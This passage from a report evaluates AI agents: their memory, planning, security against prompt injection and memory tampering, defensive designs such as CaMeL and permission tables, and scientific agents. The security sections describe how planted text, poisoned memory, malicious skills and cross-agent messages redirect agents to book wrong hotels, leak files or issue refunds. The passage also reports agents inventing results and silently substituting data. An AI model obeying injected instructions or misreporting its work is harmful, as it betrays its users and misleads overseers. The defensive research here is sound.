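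The experiments described so far mostly test working memory. In the study by Kim and colleagues, each agent starts with only the task and adds its actions and observations to a running history. If the history gets too long, the system cuts part of it. A single agent has its history in one place, while each member of a team has only part of the team's history and relies on messages for the rest. This helps explain why teams did badly in Minecraft, where every move depends on the exact state of the game.

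A model can fail to use text that is already in its working memory, and more space for text would not prevent such mistakes. Ritchie and colleagues gave Kimi K2 Turbo the current date, in September 2025, and asked for orders from late August. It searched August 2024 and then presented the results as 2025 orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found an order and then searched for the customer with an invented email address, though it recovered when the search failed.

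Time horizons also don't measure the effect of long-term memory. METR times people with little or no background on a project, such as new employees or freelancers, and gives the agent the same information. Someone who knows the project would often be faster. An agent that remembered a film's earlier drafts or a web service's last ten failures might likewise do better than its time horizon suggests, though an agent that relied on an outdated map of the servers might do worse.

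A test of memory across sessions has to cover recall, updating and forgetting, because an assistant can succeed at one and fail at another. Suppose a family tells its travel assistant about a nut allergy in January. To test recall, a researcher could ask the assistant to choose a restaurant in June without mentioning the allergy. To test updating, the researcher could tell it in March that a passport has been renewed, then check that it uses the new number. If the assistant only adds the new number to its notes, it could end up with two numbers and no way to choose between them.

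Forgetting is harder to test because, if the family asks the assistant to delete a former partner's details, it may stop mentioning them but still store them. The researcher would need to inspect the stored data, including summaries and backups, as well as the assistant's answers. Tests that reward only recall would favour a system that never deletes anything, even though a personal agent needs to be able to delete data.

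None of the experiments in this section carries memories between sessions, so how much each ability matters in the other categories can only be inferred. Updating probably matters most for infrastructure agents, because engineers keep changing the systems. A scientific agent needs to mark a result as withdrawn without deleting it, and a creative agent needs to distinguish an approved design from earlier drafts.

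### Parallel and sequential parts of the five tasks

METR regards a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because many people could work on them at the same time. Screening a thousand electrolytes is similar if the tests don't depend on one another. It becomes a longer sequence of dependent steps when the results of each batch determine what to test in the next.

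Suppose a chemist wants to run a hundred simulations that take an hour each. With enough computers, they could all finish in an hour. If an agent instead runs them in four batches of 25, using the results of each batch to choose the next, the work takes at least four hours however many agents there are. One agent may be enough, since it can start 25 simulations and wait. Separate agents are more useful when each part of the work needs its own reading and judgement.

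The table divides the five example tasks this way. The divisions are inferred from how the work is done, and the last column gives the nearest experimental evidence.

| Task | Can run in parallel | Forms a chain | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family trip | Searching for flights, hotels and activities | Agreeing dates, booking flights, then booking a hotel to match | Web searches, for the search only |
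| Refund | Claims from different customers | Finding the order, applying the policy, calculating and paying | Office and customer-support tasks |
| Electrolyte screening | Reading papers and simulating separate candidates | Using one batch's results to choose the next | Financial analysis, by analogy |
| Web service repair | Reading logs from different parts of the system | Making a change, checking its effect, then deciding on another | Command-line tasks |
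| Animated film | Backgrounds, music and separate shots, once the designs are settled | Script, character designs, storyboard and final edit | None |

For the trip, three agents could compare options at the same time, but only one should make the bookings, to avoid reserving a hotel for the wrong week. Similarly, several agents can look for the cause of the web service's problem with read-only access, while a single agent makes the changes and checks the effect of each before trying another. The command-line results support some caution about using several agents, since centralised teams did worse than single agents. However, those tasks ran in isolated test environments, where speed mattered less than it would during an outage.

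Using several agents might help in making a film once the director has approved the characters, because the agents can then work on separate shots. Any later change to a character has to reach every agent, and an agent that misses it may produce a shot that is unusable even if it is otherwise good.

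## Tests of personal and enterprise agents

The experiments on planning and coordination measured whether agents could finish a job when nobody was trying to mislead them. Personal and enterprise agents also receive hostile messages and requests from people who have no right to what they ask for. Researchers often use the same tests for both kinds of agent because both read messages, search records and act on accounts.

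Personal and enterprise agents differ in whom they can trust. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that the owner of an email assistant gains nothing by attacking it, because it can only do what the owner could do anyway. The danger comes from emails and invitations that other people send. A shop's customer service agent reads policies and product data that the shop wrote, so those are fairly safe, but any customer may try to manipulate it into doing something it shouldn't.

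### Prompt injection in simulated accounts

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early test that researchers still use, simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack. In one travel case, the user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, while an attacker plants text meant to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris. Pairing each of the 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. Ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see what happened, because a language model acting as judge might also follow the planted text.

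The models of 2024 solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even when nobody attacked them. Attacks on the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate attack detector reduced this to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well.

Newer models do much better on the same material. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 88.7% of the original tasks. The researchers also built a version in which several agents share the work. With no added defence, attacks on this version succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none of 949 against GPT-5.5. They warn that the zero may reflect the particular attacks tested, since a determined attacker would try others.

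In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) let people invent their own attacks. In a public competition with prizes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer gave no hint of it. For example, an assistant asked to look for urgent emails might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

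Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks worked more often on agents that called tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation (4.8%) than on agents that operated a screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). A model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance to attack, which seemed to depend more on how its developer had trained it.

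Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the rates understate the threat from skilled attackers, who can reuse whatever works, because they average over beginners' attempts and failed first tries. When the organisers reran attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half succeeded again on the same model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

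### Always-on assistants with real accounts

Simulated accounts leave out much of what surrounds a real assistant, such as saved files, old conversations and other people in a chat. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) therefore tested OpenClaw with working email, chat and web access, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. OpenClaw faced 169 attacks with each of five models. Their goals included leaking protected files, sending out a summary of the inbox, weakening security settings and transferring cryptocurrency. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

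Attacks sent as a stranger's messages in a shared WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack group succeeded against every model, and they make up 15 of the 169 cases. The 10.7% success rate against the most resistant model is about 18 successes, so only about three of the other 154 attacks can have worked against it. Part of the problem lies outside the model, because a harness may pass on a stranger's message in the same form as an instruction from the owner. A personal agent in a group chat should take instructions only from its owner's account, and the harness can enforce that.

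Products built on similar designs also differ in how well they resist attacks. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports an overall attack success rate of 19.4% for OpenClaw and between 16.0% and 54.9% for five variants. Attackers generally found it easier to discover what an agent could reach than to steal or destroy anything, but they can use what they discover in further attacks.

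Live tests are slow, and a mistake in one can have real effects. *ClawSafety* (2026) describes tests that instead run each of 120 cases in a fresh sandbox, which intercepts and records every outward action. Other researchers can repeat such tests exactly. But a sandbox may miss problems that depend on a real account. For example, it may not show whether a stolen file would have reached the attacker.

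### Tampering with stored memory

An assistant that keeps notes gives an attacker a way to influence later sessions. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested this on OpenClaw connected to Gmail, files and the payment service Stripe. They altered one of three things that OpenClaw keeps between sessions: its memory of facts and habits, the identity files that describe its owner and its own rules, or its skills (add-ons that may contain code). They then sent a request, usually in a separate session, that could trigger a harmful action, such as an unjustified refund or the deletion of files.

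The table shows how often the agent carried out the harmful action.

| What the researchers altered | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| Identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 88.5% | 71.5% |

A false memory can make an unusual payment look routine, and in many cases the agent then had no reason to ask about it. Wang and colleagues counted any pause for confirmation as a successful defence, so an approval gate in the payment tool would have stopped many of the financial attacks, whatever the agent remembered. The rates apply only once an attacker has sent the agent a suitable message or got a skill installed, so they don't show how often owners would suffer such an attack.

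Wang and colleagues tried several defences. The most effective was a security checklist that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to consult before acting, which cut the success rate of memory attacks from 89.2% to 17.5%. It did much less against malicious skills, which still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because their code can run without the model reading it.

Another defence told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5% on average, but the share of legitimate changes that got through also fell, from 100% to about 6%. The models evidently could not tell a real preference from a planted one by reading it. If the owner can approve a change with one tap, most legitimate changes can still go through, but each one interrupts the owner. A family might accept that for a new bank account number but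 not for every restaurant it likes.

### Private facts in the wrong setting

A personal agent can also reveal private information when nobody is attacking it. Suppose the family's assistant remembers that one child has a nut allergy. It should tell a restaurant, but it has no reason to tell a car rental company. If it did tell the rental company, a test of recall would not detect the mistake, because the assistant remembered the allergy correctly.

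Tests of OpenClaw's memory have focused on attackers. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026), for example, tests whether an attacker can extract a chosen item from short-term or long-term memory, and whether they can change it. An assistant could pass both tests and still tell the wrong company about a user's allergy without being asked.

A better test would pair each private fact with one recipient who needs it and another who does not. An assistant that always or never mentioned the allergy would then fail half the test. The recipients should include people close to the owner, since a surprise party or a medical result may need to be kept secret from some relatives. Support for this requirement currently comes more from reasoning than from measured failure rates.

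Disclosure takes a different form when an agent serves many people. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer booking a table also asks for all the allergies that earlier customers have reported. The restaurant can prevent this disclosure by denying the agent access to other customers' records, so the agent doesn't need a subtle sense of context.

### Simulated workplaces and service desks

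Enterprise tests place more weight on whether an agent follows procedures and uses business records correctly. Ritchie and colleagues, for example, used a simulated computer-parts shop with databases of customers, orders, products, support tickets and employees. People with experience in customer support wrote the tasks, and a language model graded the results against detailed instructions written by people. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, and CRMArena-Pro simulates a sales and service department.

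Several failures in the computer-parts shop involved small misunderstandings that would matter in a refund. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled without a space. Three models got an empty search result and told the customer the shop did not sell the cards. Ritchie and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried other searches instead. A refund agent that accepted the first empty result might tell a customer that a real order did not exist.

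In another case, a customer mentioned the name on her account so that the agent could find it, and GPT-5 took this as an instruction to change the name. No attacker was involved. With permission to edit accounts, which a refund agent doesn't need, it could have made her record wrong.

Peters-Gill and colleagues used AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent and four specialists answer questions about industrial equipment. They found 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written, for example because the database had no data for the requested dates, and removed them to make the comparison fairer. A company should put such tasks back, because a good agent needs to report missing data. In the remaining tasks, some agents used data for a nearby period or a different machine without saying so.

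### Scoring repeated success

A service desk receives the same kind of request many times, so one correct answer is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, therefore repeats each task and measures how often the agent succeeds on every attempt. Its successor, τ²-bench, also lets the simulated customer use tools, just as a real customer may have to change a setting or upload a photograph.

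Suppose an agent succeeds on task *i* with probability *pᵢ*. Its chance of succeeding in all of *k* independent runs is *pᵢ*ᵏ, and the average of this over the tasks is usually written pass^*k*. The score pass@*k* instead averages 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task, pass^8 is about 17%, while pass@8 is almost 100%.

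Researchers have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, they can calculate what share of the possible choices of *k* runs contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs and *k* = 4, 70 of the 210 possible choices contain only successes, so the estimate is 33%. Raising 80% to the fourth power would give 41%, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average because it ignores the uncertainty in the 80%.

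The repeated score also distinguishes agents with the same single-run score. One agent might always handle 80% of refund types correctly and always fail on the rest, while another has an 80% chance of handling any type correctly. Both score 80% in a single run, but over eight runs the first still scores 80% and the second scores 17%. The shop can use the first agent by sending the types it fails on to staff. It can't predict which refunds the second will get wrong, and two customers with the same complaint may get different answers.

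The best model in the computer-parts test succeeded on about 60% of tasks. A model with that average could have a repeated score (the share of tasks it completes in all four of four runs) anywhere from 13% to 60%, depending on how its failures are distributed. A company choosing an agent should therefore ask for the repeated score or run its own cases several times.

Pass@*k* is the more relevant measure for mistakes that customers can exploit. If an agent wrongly approves a refund in 5% of conversations, a customer who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting one. A limit on repeated claims can reduce this risk even if the agent does not improve.

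### Separating instructions from data

Several defences limit what can happen if an attacker deceives the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs, all based on the rule that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it.

In the simplest design, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A more flexible agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If its owner asks it to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and email the manager. A malicious calendar entry can then change what the email says, but it cannot add a second recipient. Another design gives each document to a separate model that can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no.

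CaMeL, which researchers introduced in 2025, develops this approach further. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it combines two models with ordinary software that checks their work. For the family trip, it could work as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads the family's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no emails or web pages. It writes a short program that finds the flight confirmation, takes the arrival date from it, searches for hotels and reserves the cheapest suitable one.
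2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the confirmation and the hotel descriptions when the program needs a fact from them. It returns a date or a price, which the privileged model never sees.
3. An interpreter (software that runs the program) keeps track of where each value came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. The policy might allow the passport number to go to the airline and nobody else.

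A fake hotel confirmation can mislead the quarantined model, but it cannot make the program email passport scans, because the program has no step that does so. This protection works even if the attack goes undetected.

The injected text can still change an answer, for example by giving a false price or claiming that a hotel offers free cancellation, and the program would then book the wrong hotel. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also identifies a leak. Suppose the program contacts one hotel if the quarantined model answers "yes" and another if it answers "no". An attacker might make that answer depend on a private note, then learn what the note says by seeing which hotel receives the request. Labels that follow only the data do not catch this, because the note itself never leaves the system.

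The protection can also fail when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL, to summarise job applications from a database and send the summary to a colleague. One database entry contained a malicious instruction. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinating agent then included it in its message to the third. The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address. To prevent this, the researchers made agents pass instructions and data through separate channels.

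### The cost in completed tasks

In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the separate channels reduced it to zero. But on AssetOpsBench, CaMeL also lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by another 0.85 points for the strongest two.

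Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can take an extra step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the paths already in its program. The researchers also had to describe the exact format of each tool's output in advance. They ran CaMeL without any policies on where data may go, so it could complete fewer tasks with such policies in place.

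Beurer-Kellner and colleagues were more optimistic about email and calendar assistants. They argued that untrusted messages should rarely determine which actions such an assistant takes, so a plan made in advance would limit it only slightly. They did not measure this, but the results from AssetOpsBench don't refute it, because diagnosing a machine often requires deciding what to check next, whereas the steps for booking a hotel are more predictable. If every suitable hotel is full, the assistant can ask the family to approve a new plan.

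CaMeL suits the refund less well because its plan comes from the user's request, and the user may be a customer lying about a broken lamp. Separating the request from the data would protect the agent from text hidden in a product review, but it would not show whether the customer deserves the money. Under another of the six designs, the shop can remove the customer's original wording before the agent writes its final reply, so that instructions in the complaint cannot shape what the reply promises. The shop also needs to limit what each customer can obtain.

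### Access tied to the person asking

The second defence gives an agent only the rights of the person it is serving. When a customer signs in, the shop's server attaches their identity to every tool call, and the model cannot change it. The order database then returns only that customer's orders, even if someone persuades the model to request a stranger's.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that this would not reduce usefulness for an honest user, who doesn't need other people's records. That is plausible for refunds, though they did not measure it. It may be harder to achieve inside a company because of the conflicting permissions that Pan and colleagues described.

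In *LivePI*, Zhao and colleagues tested a related defence that filtered what OpenClaw read and checked each tool call against fixed rules before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded and interrupted 1.00% of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. But the researchers had designed the rules for these attacks, and the checks did not depend mainly on who was asking. The 1% figure is encouraging for checks before tool calls in general, but it is a poor estimate of how often identity checks would interrupt a shop's ordinary work.

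Identity checks are less useful for a personal agent than for an enterprise one, since a family's assistant already has permission to read all of the family's mail. They would help in group chats, where a stranger should have no permissions. In other cases, the builder has to limit the agent's access to what the task requires, as well as to what the user is allowed to see or do.

### Permissions for the family trip

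Li and colleagues compared eight agent platforms and found none that both ran on the user's own device and had security fit for a large company. A family therefore can't assume its assistant comes with suitable limits.

| What the assistant uses | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Accept them only from the family's own accounts, even in a group chat |
| Email | Search for messages about this trip; let a model without tools read them |
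| Calendar | See when people are free, but not the descriptions of events; add entries for the trip |
| Travel sites | Search freely; treat everything on them as data |
| Passport details | Pass them to the chosen airline or hotel after the family agrees, without showing them to the model |
| Payments | Pay only after the family approves the recipient, total, dates and cancellation terms |
| Messages | Draft freely; ask before writing to a new recipient |
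| Memory | Save preferences that the family states; ask before saving anything taken from outside text |
| Everything else | No new skills, deleted mail, changed security settings or other programs |

The calendar rule comes from the booking assistant that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyse. The assistant only needs to know which days are free, but event descriptions can contain text written by other people.

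The family should need to approve only a few steps. Searching and comparing need no approval, and the family can approve a flight and a hotel together on one screen. A screen is better than a spoken summary because people find it much harder to review an action by voice, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note. Even a careful reader can miss private data that an attacker has hidden in a message, so the software should also check where the contents of each message came from.

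Under these rules, the assistant might still extract a false booking reference or arrival date from the fake hotel confirmation. It cannot send the passport scans to the address in the message without asking, because that address is new. The false date could still lead to a booking for the wrong night, so the approval screen should show the hotel dates next to flight dates taken directly from the airline's record.

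### Permissions for the refund

The refund agent needs access to much less information, but its limits have to hold for thousands of strangers.

| What the agent uses | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Identity | Act only for the signed-in customer, as the server identifies them |
| Orders | Read that customer's orders and earlier refunds |
| Refund policy | Read the current version |
| Other records | No access to other customers or staff; no changes to names, addresses or payment details |
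| Refunds up to €100 | Pay without approval, to the original payment method and never more than the item cost |
| Refunds above €100 | Prepare the case for an employee to decide |
| Repeated claims | Pay once per item; stop at a limit for each customer and a daily limit for the shop |
| Replies | Answer this customer only, with links from an approved list |
| Memory | Keep nothing from one customer for the next; record each decision, the evidence and the policy clause in the case file |

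The payment tool can enforce most of these rules, including the daily limit, which keeps small undeserved refunds from adding up. The shop has to rely on tests and staff to judge whether a €40 refund is justified. It can collect past cases, run each one eight times and see which kinds the agent always gets right. The cases should include vague complaints, missing orders and customers who change their story. The agent can then settle a late delivery by itself, while a parent's message about a child using the card without permission goes to an employee until the agent handles such cases correctly every time.

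## Trials and audits of scientific agents

A scientific agent often works on questions that nobody has answered, so its users can't check its work against known answers the way a shop can compare a refund agent's decisions with thousands of past cases. Instead, users have to test its hypotheses in a laboratory, reproduce its analyses, or ask specialists to judge its work.

### From a question to a revised hypothesis

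A research agent might start with the question of which electrolytes would let a battery charge in freezing weather. It searches the literature, proposes a hypothesis and designs an experiment. It then analyses the results, revises or abandons the hypothesis, and repeats the cycle. The experiment can be a simulation, a new analysis of old data, or physical work by people or robots.

The plan becomes long because each cycle depends on earlier ones. The agent also needs a lasting record of its evidence. If it rejected an electrolyte because of a faulty simulation, it can correct the mistake later only if it recorded why. Builders often assign reading, proposing and criticising to separate agents, which can work in parallel. The agent that proposed an idea then isn't the only one to judge it.

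*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's Co-Scientist built on the company's Gemini 2.0 models. A scientist states a goal and any constraints, and a supervisor agent assigns tasks to six kinds of specialist agent. A generation agent searches the web and proposes hypotheses, and a reflection agent reviews them for errors and novelty. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in pairs, often by simulating a debate, and an evolution agent combines or rewrites the winners. A fifth agent groups similar ideas, and a sixth passes recurring criticisms back to the others. The system regularly saves its state in a persistent memory, so it can build on earlier rounds and resume after a crash.

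Co-Scientist's reflection agent needs more than the model's own knowledge. When Gottweis and colleagues gave it a search tool, it stopped the system from inventing hypotheses that seemed novel but were implausible.

Co-Scientist's ranking agent rates hypotheses with Elo, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. Across 203 research goals, the best hypotheses got higher ratings the longer Co-Scientist ran. But a model judges these debates too, so a high rating doesn't establish that a hypothesis is true. Specialists also ranked Co-Scientist's answers against those of three other models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came out narrowly ahead, with an average rank of 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), where a random order would average 2.5.

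### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Laboratory tests provide stronger evidence. Gottweis and colleagues tested several sets of Co-Scientist's suggestions on human cells or small tissue models.

| What Co-Scientist suggested | Number tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer | 5 | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia | 3 | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
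| Drug combinations, each tried on two kinds of leukaemia cell | 7 | 2 were more effective than expected from the separate drugs in both kinds |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis (scarring) | 3 | Drugs aimed at 2 of them reduced fibrosis |

These rates measure the combined work of the agent and specialists. For example, oncologists picked the first five drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 highest-ranked suggestions, so they deserve part of the credit for the three successes.

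KIRA6, the successful drug in the second row, also looks less promising across all the cells tested. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for the non-leukaemia control cells. But two of the other three leukaemia types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so raising the dose enough to affect them would affect the control cells first. Gottweis and colleagues describe the tests as an early check that cannot replace trials in animals and patients.

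In another test, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain mobile pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species, a question they had already answered but not published. Within two days, its top hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts. This is good evidence that the agent can propose a correct mechanism. However, the microbiologists had chosen a question they knew had an interesting answer, and finding such a question is often a large part of the research.

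Newer models still propose many things that fail. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 biological targets. Outside companies tested the designs, and 26.7% of those from Mythos Preview and 22.6% of those from Claude Opus 4.8 worked. These rates are useful to a laboratory that can test many designs cheaply, but unacceptable for anyone who has to rely on a single design.

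### How many of an agent's statements are correct

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, analyses existing data in runs of up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. In each cycle, Kosmos assigns up to ten tasks to data analysis and literature agents, then summarises their results in a "world model", a structured record that all later tasks draw on. At the end it writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites a paper or the code behind it.

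Mitchener and colleagues had specialists check 102 statements from three reports without showing them the cited papers or code, so that the check would be independent. The specialists confirmed 79.4% of the statements overall. They confirmed 85.5% (47 of 55) of those from data analysis and 82.1% (23 of 28) of those from the literature, but only 57.9% (11 of 19) of those that interpreted the two together. Because the sample of interpretations was so small, the true rate for interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

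A report's interpretations are usually what a scientist wants most, but a citation doesn't make them correct. In one run, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and closely reproduced the results of a study it had not seen. It also concluded that the brains were not making more of certain molecules from scratch. But the data showed only the amount of each molecule, not how fast the brain produced it, so they could not settle the question. A reader who followed the citation would find real data and working code, but would need to know enough biology to notice the gap.

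Collaborating scientists estimated that a 20-cycle run did about six months of their work. Mitchener and colleagues' own estimate was about 707 hours, or four months, allowing 15 minutes to read each paper and two hours for each of the 166 data analyses in an average run. Both figures measure the amount of work, and a person might have reached the same conclusion after reading far fewer papers. At two hours each, checking the 55 statements from data analysis by reproducing them would take 110 hours, much longer than the runs that produced them.

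### Agents given unpublished research questions

Kosmos starts with an existing dataset. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could manage more of the research themselves by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's input data no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

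The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no signal could work.

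The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' but abandoned them too soon. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated negative results as final. They also had other models review their drafts. These models found many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

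The agents also lost track of their instructions, and both exceeded a nine-page limit. But Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the coordinating agent caught it each time because it had been instructed to check. This supports having one agent check another's factual claims, but offers less support for using agents to decide whether a whole line of research is worth pursuing.

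Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged weak negative findings. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, most of the same problems appeared, but this agent used up its budget in just over two days. Stronger models have come out since, so the rejections are better evidence about which parts of research are hard for agents than about what the newest agents can do.

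### Who discovered the enzyme system

It can be difficult to tell how much of an interesting result came from the agent. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for unusual examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They selected 3,500 enzymes and narrowed these to 20. One agent then noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for one of the enzymes. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a common method of editing genes, but Anthropic's researchers have not worked out what it does.

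Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen objected that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years but had not published. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had regularly used Claude for code and manuscripts and had shared key findings with it. He worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* (2026) found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work.

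Mestre's dated drafts could show whether his team found the pattern first. A complete log of the run could show what Anthropic's scientists asked for and which data the agents read. It would not show what the model had learned during training, so an outsider would need access to the training data to rule out Mestre's concern. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* (2026) reports that Mestre's group had analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its agents found, so the two groups could have reached the same result independently.

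People also contributed to Anthropic's result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that the company's scientists chose the kind of enzyme to look for and that human staff did all the laboratory work. Some biologists question whether a pattern with no known function counts as a discovery. One argues in Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) that finding odd clusters of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what they do. It is fairer to credit the agents with finding a promising lead than with a discovery.

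The dispute also adds a requirement for an agent's memory, since scientists who share unpublished results need to know whether the company may train on them. Mestre decided to stop using Claude even though nobody had shown that his data had leaked.

### Agents that run instruments

Co-Scientist and Kosmos do only computational work, and people decide whether to act on their suggestions. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next physical experiment and robots carry it out. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known trial, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The A-Lab relies more on specialised algorithms than on a general language model, but it has the same basic loop as an agent.

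The A-Lab's robots mix and heat powders, then measure the product by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. An algorithm analyzes the pattern to determine whether the synthesis worked. If it failed, the system changes the recipe and repeats the experiment. Chemistry World reports that the lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days. Its team claimed to have made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, a success rate of 71%.

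Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined these compounds and two more that the team had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. In their view, the A-Lab had misidentified most of them, and the rest were already in the literature. Many of the predicted crystals had each element in its own regular positions, but in real crystals different elements can share the same positions at random. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with such shared positions. The two versions can have diffraction patterns too similar for the test to distinguish.

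Leeman and colleagues also criticised the A-Lab team for looking only for a match with the predicted material, because a known material or a mixture might match the data equally well. Before claiming that a material is new, a team therefore needs to try to explain the data with known materials.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the platform that predicted the materials, not necessarily new to science, and so dropped the claim that had made the trial famous. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, with four inconclusive. They had also removed one compound because it was in the training data by mistake. Independent reviewers checked the reanalysis, so the A-Lab probably identified its products better than Leeman and colleagues believed, but the confirmed successes are only 62% of the original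 58 targets.

An algorithm interpreted the A-Lab's physical measurements and used the results to choose the next experiment, so the measurements were not a fully independent check. One misreading could both produce a false success and misdirect later experiments. According to VentureBeat, Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, conceded to critics that a person could analyse the measurements better.

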